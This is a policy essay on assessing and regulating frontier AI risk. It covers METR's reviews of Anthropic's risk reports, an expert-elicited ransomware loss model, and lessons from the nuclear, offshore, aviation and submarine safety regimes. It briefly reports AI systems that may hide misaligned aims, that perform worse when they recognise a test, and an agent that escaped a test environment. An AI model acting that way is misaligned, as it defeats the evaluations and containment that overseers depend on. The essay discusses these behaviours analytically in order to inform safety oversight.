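The most thorough outside checks of a developer's risk assessment so far are voluntary. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. METR therefore doesn't risk losing a fee if a company dislikes its conclusions, but the company could deny it access for future reviews.

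Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is closer to a safety case than to a numerical risk model. Its argument is a chain of claims, one of which is that severe hidden misalignment (an AI secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend) is "very unlikely". METR published two reviews of parts of the report and a separate investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | What Anthropic could remove | Main conclusion |
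|---|---|---|---|
| Review of misalignment risks, October | The internal version of the risk report | Anything, including the whole review; it removed nothing | Risk was probably low, but the evidence was inadequate |
| Review of risks from automated research, November | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Non-public information | Risk was low, but the models may have crossed a warning threshold |
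| Investigation of the speed of progress, November | Internal data and interviews, over about 11 weeks | Non-public information; it removed most of the best evidence | Progress was about twice as fast as before |

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The reviewers had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. A regulator who read only the conclusion would miss these reservations. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, the finding might not hold for the next model.

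In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models covered by the report had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. Anthropic sets that threshold itself, and its August report records that the threshold has changed since the previous report. A reviewer can object to such a change but cannot reverse it.

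METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how fast the company's models were improving. The estimate that the rate had doubled is uncertain, and Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Readers cannot narrow that range because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that it had been censored and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. If METR had not kept that right, the public might have mistaken a heavily edited report for a complete one.

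Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose post appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the danger. That justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, but not from a regulator who can keep it confidential. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could read the full assessment and decide whether the developer had cut too much from the public version.

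Voluntary review can still change what a company does. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic proposed changes, and METR updated its review to account for them. Anthropic has since promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and METR expects different terms for future reviews.

However, Anthropic invited this scrutiny and decided what METR could see and publish. METR cannot compel a company to hand over a document, delay a release or correct a report. It also cannot review a developer that refuses, and the developers that most need checking may be the least likely to agree.

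## Are AI risk models reliable enough to decide a release?

AI risk models are not yet reliable enough to decide whether to release a system when its estimated risk is close to the acceptable limit. They are reliable enough when the estimate is far from that limit, and they can also help to rank dangers and choose safeguards. Better auditing would not make them reliable enough for close decisions, because an auditor can confirm that a developer followed the method without knowing whether the estimate is right.

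### How a test score becomes an estimate of harm

The nine cyberattack models from Murray and colleagues are a detailed example of how analysts make these estimates. In one scenario, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its public-facing software. The group steals the company's data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. The analysts first estimated the yearly losses without AI.

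| Input | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Chance of spreading to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
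| Chance of success at each of five other steps | 60–80% | 80–90% | 90–100% |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

An attack succeeds only if all nine steps do, and the most likely success rates for the steps multiply to 6.4%. Ten groups making 200 attempts each a year would succeed about 128 times and cause about $104 million in losses. With one group, the loss would be about $10 million, and with 40 it would be about $417 million. These figures are a rough check, since the full model uses ranges rather than single values.

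Nobody has counted these groups, so the analysts assumed that 700 gangs and individuals rent ransomware from larger operators, then multiplied that number by the estimated shares that had enough skill, attacked firms of this size and used these methods. Even the better-documented inputs are uncertain. One survey found that 56% of victims had paid and recovered their data, while two firms that track ransoms put the share that pay at about 30%.

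Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI using tasks from two sets of hacking tests. For each task, they judged how the inputs would change if criminals had an AI system that could solve it and every easier task. They stated how confident they were in their ranges, discussed their answers, and then gave a second set.

A Bayesian network combines the experts' answers. It is a diagram of linked probabilities, in which the chance of success at each step depends on the AI system's test score and on success at the step before. Each run of the simulation uses the ranges of one expert, picked at random, so that a pessimist's estimates stay together and don't cancel out against an optimist's.

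Wisakanto and colleagues offer a broader but coarser method. Assessors examine a system's abilities, knowledge and access to tools, trace how each could lead to harm in society, and record their evidence and assumptions. They rate likelihood and severity in bands, which a workbook combines into a report card. Bands reflect uncertainty better than exact figures, but they can be too wide to show whether a system is within a risk limit. If a disaster has a yearly chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 and would cost between $100 million and $1 billion, the expected yearly loss ranges from $100,000 to $10 million.

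The broader method does address a gap in the SaferAI models, whose scenarios had to be narrow for the models to be accurate. A regulator deciding on a release would want to know the effect on total risk, and Murray and colleagues say that covering much more of that risk would take many more models.

Developers mostly publish test scores and qualitative arguments. One reader could take "very unlikely" in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report to mean 1 in 20, and another 1 in 10,000.

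### How far experts disagree

Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine disagreed much more about numbers of attackers and amounts of damage than about chances of success, and their disagreement about numbers and amounts grew as the test tasks became harder. These estimates are therefore least certain for the most capable systems, which a regulator would worry about most.

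Some experts gave odd answers. One estimated that an input's value with AI would be a third of its starting value without AI, and another gave the same answer for every task, however hard. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average did not reliably give wider ranges, so a narrow range was weak evidence that an expert was right.

Only the ransomware scenario had a human panel. For the other eight, the analysts prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five kinds of security specialist. When these simulated experts also assessed the ransomware scenario, their probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average, but their estimates of numbers and amounts were up to 70% lower. The human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one, a difference that could easily change whether a system passes.

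In two of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 oddly appeared to reduce the risk in the simulated panels' estimates. This was partly because the simulated experts thought such tools might mislead skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the ones they started from, which lowered the averages. A developer could mistake the apparent reduction for evidence of safety.

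The result also depends on how the experts' estimates are combined. Suppose eight experts put the added loss from a system at $50 million a year and a ninth puts it at $1 billion. The average is about $156 million and the median is $50 million. If the limit is $100 million, the system fails on the average but passes on the median.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Results also depend on who builds the model. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports on ASSURANCE, a European project that tested the size of this effect by having seven teams analyse the same ammonia storage plant. The teams, which included Britain's safety regulator, received the same documents, visited the site and could question the staff. Six teams estimated probabilities, while the seventh used a deterministic method and counted how many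 independent failures each accident would require.

The six teams' first estimates of how often the same accident would happen differed by a factor of up to about 25,000. The teams then agreed on basic facts, such as the length of each pipe and the number of deliveries a year, and recalculated.

| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, at first | After agreeing on basic facts |
|---|---|---|
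| Break in a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Break in a 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Failure of the arm that unloads ships | 1,400 | 620 |
| Failure of the arm that unloads trucks | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

For the 10-inch pipe, the teams had been analysing lengths from 10 to 900 metres, so agreeing on a length removed most of the gap. The truck arm was different. One team had divided the accident into four causes, found failure data for only one, and guessed the other three. Those guesses determined its result, and no agreement about the plant could correct them. (The last row widened because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold.)

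AI risk models are more like the truck arm than the pipe. Developers could quickly agree on a definition of "criminal group", but they would still have to guess how often criminals would succeed with a system that no criminal has used.

The teams also disagreed about consequences. For a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some assumed that all the ammonia escaped at once, others assumed that an outer concrete wall held the liquid, and one assumed that only part of the roof broke. Such differences mattered for practical decisions. Dutch planners used a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000 as a limit for existing plants. One team estimated that the area where residents faced at least that risk had an average radius of 125 metres around the plant, while another estimated 1,310 metres.

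Lauridsen and colleagues describe an earlier European exercise in which each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. A regulator should therefore not rely on the range a developer gives for its own estimate, even if the developer is honest.

The rankings were more encouraging. In the first round, all six teams that used probabilities ranked the rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely accident, and four of them ranked an accident involving the ship's unloading arm as the most likely. The deterministic team ranked the tank rupture among the most likely, because it would take only one or two failures. Lauridsen and colleagues object that counting safeguards means little unless somebody also judges how strong they are.

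### The shortage of evidence to check against

The chemical teams had failure records to consult, and researchers can test some of their models by deliberately releasing ammonia. *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion* describes how 21 teams, between 2021 and 2024, checked their predictions of the gas's spread against measurements from field trials in the 1980s and 1990s.

Nobody can run a trial of an AI catastrophe. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that some AI risks, such as loss of control, have no precedent, so early risk models must rely heavily on expert judgment. The US nuclear regulator also uses expert judgment, so this reliance does not rule the models out.

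But nuclear experts have more data. Even if no plant of a given design has melted down, operators have tested its pumps and generators many times. A modern AI system has no such parts to test, and Wisakanto and colleagues add that it may fail in ways that nobody included in the risk model. Even with data on components, the Lewis committee could not tell whether the Reactor Safety Study's probabilities were too high or too low.

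Experiments could replace some of the guesses about AI. Researchers could ask volunteers to attack a test network, give half of them an AI system, and compare success rates. In the invented hacking example, the comparison would help show whether 7% or 10% was closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues note that such studies are expensive, cannot realistically include the best state hackers, and measure only systems that already exist.

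### Why test scores are a weak starting point

Advanced AI systems increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them. If a system performs worse in a test than it would for a criminal, its score understates the danger, and experts who start from that score are likely to underestimate the risk too. Touzet and colleagues argue more generally that a system's behaviour in a laboratory is unlikely to show how it will behave elsewhere. They call for research into how test results relate to real-world risk.

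Turning a test score into an input for a risk model also loses information. When Murray and colleagues wrote their paper, the best result they knew of on one of the two test sets was from an OpenAI system that had solved five of 47 tasks. The analysts had ranked those five tasks 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. Their model needed a single level of ability, so they added up the ranks, got 113, and treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, whose ranks add up to 105. Those 14 included 12 tasks that the system had failed and left out the three hard ones that it had solved.

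Neither test set measures how well AI can deceive people. Yet the largest estimated increase in risk from the AI of October 2025 was in a phishing scenario, where criminals trick staff with fake emails. AI may well help a great deal with phishing, but these test scores provide little evidence of how much.

Scores also go out of date quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in February 2025, solved about 20% of the tasks in the other test set. By October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of those its developer ran. Questioning a human panel takes weeks or months, so a new model could appear before the experts finish assessing the last one. The analysts also estimated what would happen if a system could solve every task, and those estimates are probably more relevant today. However, once a system solves every task, its score cannot rise even if its abilities improve.

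### Does a number do more harm than good?

Critics of mandatory risk estimates can argue that a precise figure hides all this uncertainty and rewards developers for choosing favourable assumptions. The ransomware model's loss estimate, for example, is the product of twelve factors: the number of groups, the number of attempts, the nine steps and the cost of a successful attack. A developer who lowered each factor by 10% would cut the estimate by 72%, from $104 million to about $29 million. Every changed input would still be within its published range, so an auditor who checked them one at a time would have no obvious reason to object.

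This objection is serious because the incentive to underestimate risk is real. German banks estimated lower default rates for the same firms when the estimates affected how much capital they had to hold.

Defenders of quantitative risk estimates reply that a developer who releases a system has already judged the risk acceptable, even if it never writes down a figure. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a Stanford University risk analyst whose work Touzet and colleagues cite, made a broader case for quantitative analysis in 1996. She described six levels at which analysts can treat uncertainty, from identifying a hazard, through worst-case estimates, to a set of probability curves that shows how far experts disagree. Somebody can usually imagine a worse "worst case", and two "conservative" estimates may be conservative to very different degrees, so neither kind of estimate helps much in comparing risks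 or deciding how much to spend on reducing them.

Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. When Murray and colleagues estimated how often each ransomware group attacks, they assumed in one of their three calculations that about 10% of attacks succeed, which gave 350 attempts a year. But the steps in their model multiply to a success rate of 6.4%, which would have given about 550. The mistake probably made little difference, since they settled on 200 for other reasons, but a reader could not have found it if they had only described the attacks as "frequent".

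Defenders of risk models are right that developers should have to publish their estimates, with ranges and reasons. But that doesn't mean a regulator should let an estimate alone decide a release. An estimate can be useful for exposing assumptions and still be much too uncertain to compare with a risk limit.

### What common guidelines could fix

International guidelines could remove much of the disagreement that arises because people are answering different questions. The guidelines could define the main scenarios precisely, including where each begins and ends, and set a common baseline without AI. Lauridsen and colleagues recommend precise definitions for the most severe accidents in particular, and want analysts to report their assumptions clearly enough for the authorities to trace them.

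Guidelines could also set rules for questioning experts. They could require a minimum number of experts, chosen by someone other than the developer, and fix the rule for combining their answers before anyone sees the results. They could ask for separate estimates of rare, extreme losses, which Murray and colleagues believe would be more accurate than expecting experts to account for such losses in an average. A regulator could occasionally have two panels assess the same system independently to measure how much results vary between teams.

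However, guidelines cannot make up for missing evidence. If every developer had to use the same formula to convert a test score into a criminal's chance of success, their estimates would agree much better, but a mistake in the formula would affect all of them. Guidelines would also not reveal scenarios that nobody has thought of. Standard methods had limited success in banking, where using the same three technical choices reduced the differences between banks' trading models by only about a third.

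### Decisions that a rough model can support

Some decisions do not require an accurate total. If the invented hacking model has half the true number of criminal groups, its loss estimates for two competing AI systems will both be half what they should be, but the more dangerous system will still have the higher estimate. Errors cancel less completely when the scenarios have little in common, such as phishing and espionage. Even so, the chemical teams mostly agreed on which accidents were most likely, though their probability estimates differed enormously.

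Choosing safeguards is similar. In the ransomware model, a defence that halves the chance of running malicious code halves the expected loss, whether there are 10 groups or 40. Building the model can also reveal a step that attackers rarely manage without AI, which shows developers where help from their system would be most dangerous. Murray and colleagues say their results may already be useful for setting such priorities.

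A model meant for release decisions would also need to account for the developer's safeguards. The SaferAI models assume that criminals have unrestricted use of the AI system, so strong safeguards don't lower the estimated risk. The analysts suggest multiplying that estimate by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, which experts would also have to estimate.

Rough models can also support a pass or a fail when the result is far from the limit. In the ASSURANCE project, the organisers invented a dense population close to the plant. For accidents with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, the Dutch limit would have allowed 10 deaths. The teams' estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000, so every team found that the plant was over the limit, even though their estimates differed by up to a factor of 100.

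An AI regulator could write rules that allow for disagreement between risk estimates. Suppose estimates from independent panels typically differ by up to a factor of ten. With a risk limit of $100 million, the regulator could approve a system whose risk is estimated at less than $10 million and reject one estimated at more than $1 billion. In between, it would treat the risk estimate as inconclusive and require stronger safeguards or begin with a limited release to screened customers.

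The hypothetical system would fall in this middle band whether the experts chose 7% (an added loss of $90 million) or 10% ($180 million), so the developer would gain nothing by arguing for the lower figure. It could still be tempted to lower an estimate from $12 million to $9 million, but in that case the true risk would probably be under the limit anyway.

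## Who decides how much risk is acceptable, and how must a developer show it?

In older dangerous industries, a public body usually decides how much risk is acceptable, but it seldom relies on a single number to decide whether a plant or product may operate. AI developers mostly set their own level of acceptable risk. For decades, regulators in other industries have asked companies to stay under a numerical limit, to argue a safety case, or to meet fixed requirements that don't depend on probability. The invented hacking system would be treated differently under each method.

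### The American nuclear goals

The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 pushed the NRC to say how safe a reactor had to be. Congress had required "adequate protection" of the public in 1954 but left the regulator to work out what that meant. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed the first trial numbers in 1980, based on a comparison with coal. Pollution from a coal plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated, so the committee proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output from a nuclear plant, and a goal of fewer than two.

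The NRC's commissioners adopted their final goals in August 1986, after a two-year trial of an earlier version. Nobody living near a plant should bear "significant additional risk", and the risk to society should be no greater than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two numbers give these goals a meaning:

- For people within a mile of a plant, the average risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents.
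- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other causes.

An American's yearly risk of accidental death was then roughly 1 in 2,000, so the first number comes to about 1 in 2 million.

In 1990 the NRC's commissioners decided that risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards, even though a sample of plants had done better than the health goals required. They used the goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole were strict enough, and endorsed a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of core damage as a benchmark for the same purpose. This contradicts Behrens and Özcan's description of the American nuclear figures as thresholds that operators must show they meet.

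The NRC's 1986 policy proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define "large". Staff spent years looking for a definition, found that any they chose would make the guideline far stricter than the health goals, and gave up in 1993. A legislature could have the same problem if it limited the probability of an AI "catastrophe" before defining the term.

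### Britain's tolerable risks

The British numbers came from a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear station called Sizewell B. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992 after public comment and a second inquiry. HSE wrote that the final judgement belonged to the people who had to bear the risk, not to experts alone.

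| Yearly risk of death for one person | What it means | HSE's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Most that a worker should face | About the most that large groups of workers ordinarily accept |
| 1 in 10,000 | Most that a member of the public should face from a large plant | Ten times stricter than for workers, and about the average risk of dying in traffic |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for new nuclear stations | The second inquiry proposed it, and new stations could meet it |
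| 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | Similar to the risk of electrocution at home, which does not change how people behave |

Even after a plant meets the limit, its operator must keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would be impracticable or cost far more than it was worth.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) added a limit for disasters. If an accident at a single major industrial site could kill 50 or more people, HSE regards the risk as intolerable when the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE derived this limit from Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk from a group of industrial installations to be just tolerable after improvements. HSE therefore extended a political decision about one place to other sites.

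HSE also admits that its limits for individuals "rarely bite". Most industries do much better than the limits require, and public concern about a hazard often matters more than the limit itself. The duty to keep reducing risk probably affects what operators do from day to day more than the limits do.

### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, on 6 July 1988. FABIG's *Piper Alpha Platform, North Sea, UK, 06 July 1988* records 167 deaths, two of them on a rescue vessel. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, made 106 recommendations. In 1991 the government moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), and 1992 regulations required every operator to submit a safety case. The older, more prescriptive rules had given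 companies little reason to study the particular dangers of their own platforms.

The evidence that safety-case rules made the North Sea safer is encouraging but limited. Energy Voice reports a study by University of Aberdeen economists, who allowed for the age and type of installation and found that oil and gas leaks fell by an average of 3.2% a year between 1995 and 2011, or about 40% in total. The economists credit the rules, and note that very little earlier research had tested the link. But the rules covered the whole British sector, so there were no similar British platforms without safety cases to compare, and better equipment could explain part of the fall.

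Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer whose warning about safety cases Touzet and colleagues cite, has stated that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in a review of *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, called this a "bold statement". The higher rates are weak evidence for or against safety cases, because offshore drilling is dangerous under any rules.

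### How the Nimrod's safety case became paperwork

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. A recent safety case had declared the aircraft safe. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the loss, recounts in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the original manufacturers wrote the whole safety case, taking four years and charging several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped, and very few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, although 40% of the risks in it, including the fatal one, had not been properly dealt with.

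Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's report, which blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who already believed it was safe had little reason to examine the argument closely. Haddon-Cave also complained that audits of military safety cases tended to examine process rather than substance. The FRONTIER Act's annual audit has the same weakness, since it checks only whether a developer followed its own framework.

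Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases. He recommended that the armed forces and their regulator write them in-house, keep them short, and give crews and maintenance engineers a major part in the work. He also wanted to call them "Risk Cases", so that writers would start from what could go wrong. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to the military aviation regulator set up in 2010 (UK MAA, 2014).

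His advice to write the case in-house needs care with AI. Air crews fly in the aircraft they assess, so they have a strong personal reason to find faults. An AI developer's engineers know their system just as well, but they bear little more of the risk than anyone else and may own shares in the company. They should still write the case, because a consultant would understand the system less well. But someone outside the company needs the skill to challenge the argument and the power to reject it.

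### SUBSAFE and fixed requirements

The nuclear submarine Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board. The exact cause is unknown, but the US Navy later told Congress, in testimony published by SpaceRef, that specifications had been deficient. The shipyard had recently used ultrasound to test 145 of the boat's roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints, and about one in seven of those tested was substandard.

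The Navy launched SUBSAFE that June. NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, describes it as a quality assurance programme. Inspectors want records showing that each joint is made of the right material and has passed its tests. A boat does not get its certificate without adequate evidence.

The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between the First World War and 1963, according to NAVSEA, and only one since. That was the Scorpion, which sank for unknown reasons in 1968 and did not have a SUBSAFE certificate.

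The comparison slightly overstates the programme's success. Thirteen of the 16 sank before the end of the Second World War, when submarines were much cruder. Of the three later losses, one followed a battery explosion and another a collision, so only the loss of the Thresher was clearly the kind of accident that SUBSAFE is meant to prevent. Still, no certified submarine has been lost in more than 60 years. The San Francisco, which was certified, hit an undersea mountain at full speed in 2005 and was able to surface.

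SUBSAFE works partly because it covers only flooding and recovery from it, and because engineers know what a sound pipe joint looks like.

### The hacking system under each method

Suppose an AI regulator allows a system to add up to $250 million in losses a year. The developer's experts estimate the criminals' success rate at 10%, which gives $180 million of added loss, so the system passes. An auditor's experts estimate 14%, which means 8.4 successful attacks a year instead of the 2.4 expected without the system. That gives $300 million of added loss, so the system fails. It meets the limit only if the true success rate is no higher than about 12.3%. Setting a limit makes it easy to see that the experts disagree about whether the system should pass, but it doesn't help the regulator determine which estimate is right.

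A regulator judging a safety case in the British manner would ask what else the developer could reasonably do. Suppose that screening customers would cost $10 million a year and keep a fifth of the criminal groups from using the system. The added loss would fall by a fifth:

| | Developer's estimate (10%) | Auditor's estimate (14%) |
|---|---|---|
| Added loss without screening | $180 million | $300 million |
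| Added loss with screening | $144 million | $240 million |
| Loss avoided for $10 million | $36 million | $60 million |

Screening is worth its cost whichever panel is right, so the developer should do it. It also brings both estimates under the limit. The regulator made more progress by asking about safeguards than it would have by arguing over the success rate. But if the developer had already taken every reasonable precaution, someone would still have to decide whether the remaining risk was tolerable. If no limit has been set for the safety case to meet, that decision depends on the regulator's judgement at the time.

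Fixed requirements in the style of SUBSAFE would leave out the success rate. They might require that the developer verify every customer's identity, that no single employee be able to copy the model's files, and that specialists fail in all 500 attempts to make the system carry out a forbidden attack. An inspector could check the first two much as a Navy inspector checks a pipe joint. The third is weaker than it looks, because a system whose safeguards fail once in every 1,000 attempts still has a 61% chance of withstanding 500 independent attempts, and criminals can try many more times than that.

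### Who sets the limits for AI now

Under the EU's Code and the American state laws, developers set their own risk limits, usually as a level of capability. They can also change these limits, as Anthropic did with its warning threshold for AI that automates research.

California's SB 53 specifies how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) but doesn't limit how probable one may be. HSE's limit for industrial sites uses almost the same number of deaths and also sets a maximum frequency. A developer in California could estimate a 1 in 10 chance of a catastrophe each year, publish a summary of its assessment, and release the model without exceeding any limit in the law.

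California could not simply copy the British figure. HSE warns that its criterion may not suit very different kinds of risk, and the criterion applies to only one site at a time. If 20 AI models each had a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of causing a separate catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in any year would be about 1 in 250.

The hypothetical hacking system falls outside California's definition of catastrophic risk because each attack costs $50 million and the definition applies to each incident separately. The added loss could reach $300 million a year without any of it counting as catastrophic. The FRONTIER Act, which would weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, sets no maximum probability either.

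### Using a risk limit to set a capability limit

In 2024, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a way to use risk limits without relying on unreliable risk estimates when a model is released. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, they observed that companies did not seem to use risk limits and instead defined what was too dangerous to release by what a model could do. A capability limit is easier to test, but it gives no reason for drawing the line at one score instead of another. They therefore suggested that companies first decide how much risk is too much, work out which capabilities would produce that much risk, and then base most decisions on capabilities. Risk estimates could inform decisions more directly as they became more reliable.

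In the hacking example, the $250 million limit allows a success rate of up to 12.3%. Suppose the system solves 60% of a set of hacking exercises, and the developer's and auditor's panels both think that the success rate rises in a straight line with the score, starting from 4% for a system that solves none. The developer's panel would then set the capability limit at 83% of the exercises, and the auditor's at 50%. The system would pass the developer's limit and fail the auditor's, so the disagreement would remain.

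If the regulator sets the capability limit a year before the system exists, the developer doesn't yet know what limit its system will need. It will still prefer a lenient one, but it can't adjust the estimate to fit a finished product. The limit would need regular review, because criminals may learn to do more with a system that has the same score.

Researchers have since developed the idea further than lawmakers have. Campos and colleagues built their framework around a similar translation, and Murray and colleagues have tried to work out how AI models' test scores relate to criminals' success. The EU's Code lets developers use risk estimates alongside their capability tiers but does not require them to.

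### Legislature, regulator or developer?

The case for having a legislature set the acceptable level of risk is that this is a value judgement about other people's lives. The NRC's history calls setting safety criteria a "predominantly social and political task". A limit on harm would also stay relevant longer than most technical rules. A test score can be out of date within months, but there is no obvious reason for the tolerable number of deaths to change when a new model comes out.

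Legislatures have tended to avoid setting a number for acceptable risk, perhaps because elected politicians don't want to publicly endorse a permitted number of deaths. Congress left the nuclear regulator to define "adequate protection", and the British Parliament discussed Canvey Island, but ministers decided whether the risk was acceptable.

Regulators have been more willing to set a figure, and they can revise it without a new law. They have also involved the public. HSE published all the comments it received on its 1988 document, and adopted the stricter benchmark for new nuclear stations because of the second inquiry. But regulators are unelected and open to capture, and careful consultation takes time. The NRC took seven years to go from the first recommendation to a final policy. If an AI regulator took that long, the systems it was setting limits for would no longer be in use.

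Developers can act fastest, and until governments act, a company that sets its own risk limit is better than one that sets none. Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies do this, but held that regulators should ultimately define the limits. A developer has an interest in setting a generous limit. It also has no authority over its competitors, so only a government can cap the total risk from all developers. If ten companies each released a system that added $180 million of losses a year, each could stay within a $250 million limit while the public lost an extra $1.8 billion.

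A legislature reluctant to set a risk limit itself could require the regulator to propose a numerical limit by a fixed date, consult the public, and bring it back for a vote. Legislators would then have to accept or reject the limit without having to come up with it themselves.

### Do the gravest risks need guarantees?

Touzet and colleagues want deterministic guarantees against the most severe harms. They say every industry they examined has such guarantees for unacceptable events, but they accept that strong ones are not possible for current AI systems.

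They are right about current AI. Passing 500 attack tests is evidence about a system's behaviour, but far from proof. Their claim about other industries is too broad. The NRC accepts a small chance of core damage, and SUBSAFE can establish that inspectors tested a submarine's pipes, but not that the submarine will return safely. These regimes come close to guaranteeing that particular barriers are in place, but they don't guarantee that the disaster will never happen.

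An AI regulator could ask for guarantees of the same limited kind. An inspector can confirm that a model runs on computers with no outside connection, or that a laboratory makes a DNA sequence ordered by an AI only after a person approves it. Neither check requires understanding the model. Such barriers can fail, as when one of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in the summer of 2026. They also disappear if the developer lets people download the model and run it on their own machines.

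In its framework, HSE recognises that some consequences are too extreme to accept "however small the likelihood", and it tells officials to consider banning an activity whose benefits cannot justify its risks. By that reasoning, when no adequate barrier exists, a regulator should refuse to let a developer publish a downloadable model that could help someone cause a pandemic, even if the estimated probability is very low. If the developer keeps the same model behind barriers that inspectors can check, some risk remains, and the regulator still has to say how much is acceptable.

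## What makes countries follow international safety guidelines?

Countries follow international safety guidelines most reliably when their companies would lose access to foreign markets if they didn't. Published grades help mainly when somebody acts on them, and governments that help write a guideline don't always follow it. This evidence comes from five international bodies, which deal with nuclear power, aviation, banking, medicines and vehicles. The arrangement Touzet and colleagues sketch for AI also needs common guidelines, which countries would be free to ignore unless a treaty or their own interests gave them a reason to follow them.

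| Body | Who writes the text | Legal force | Who checks compliance | What a country loses by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Experts from member states | Mostly none | Visiting experts, at the country's invitation | Little except reputation |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Member states, with advice from industry | Binding unless a state declares a difference | ICAO, which audits national regulators | Its airlines may lose routes abroad |
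| Basel Committee | Central banks and bank supervisors | None until members write it into national rules | Experts from other members, who publish grades | Some trust, and possibly its banks' entry to foreign markets |
| International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) | Medicines regulators and drug companies | None until a regulator adopts it | ICH, which surveys adoption | Companies must prepare separate evidence for its market |
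| UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), vehicle forum | Governments, with carmakers and other experts | Binding on countries that apply the regulation | National approval authorities | Other countries need not accept its approvals |

### Advice and grades without a penalty

The IAEA's safety standards bind the agency and the projects it assists, but not national regulators in general. Under a separate treaty, the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, members report on their plants and question one another every three years, but the treaty sets no penalty for a poor answer.

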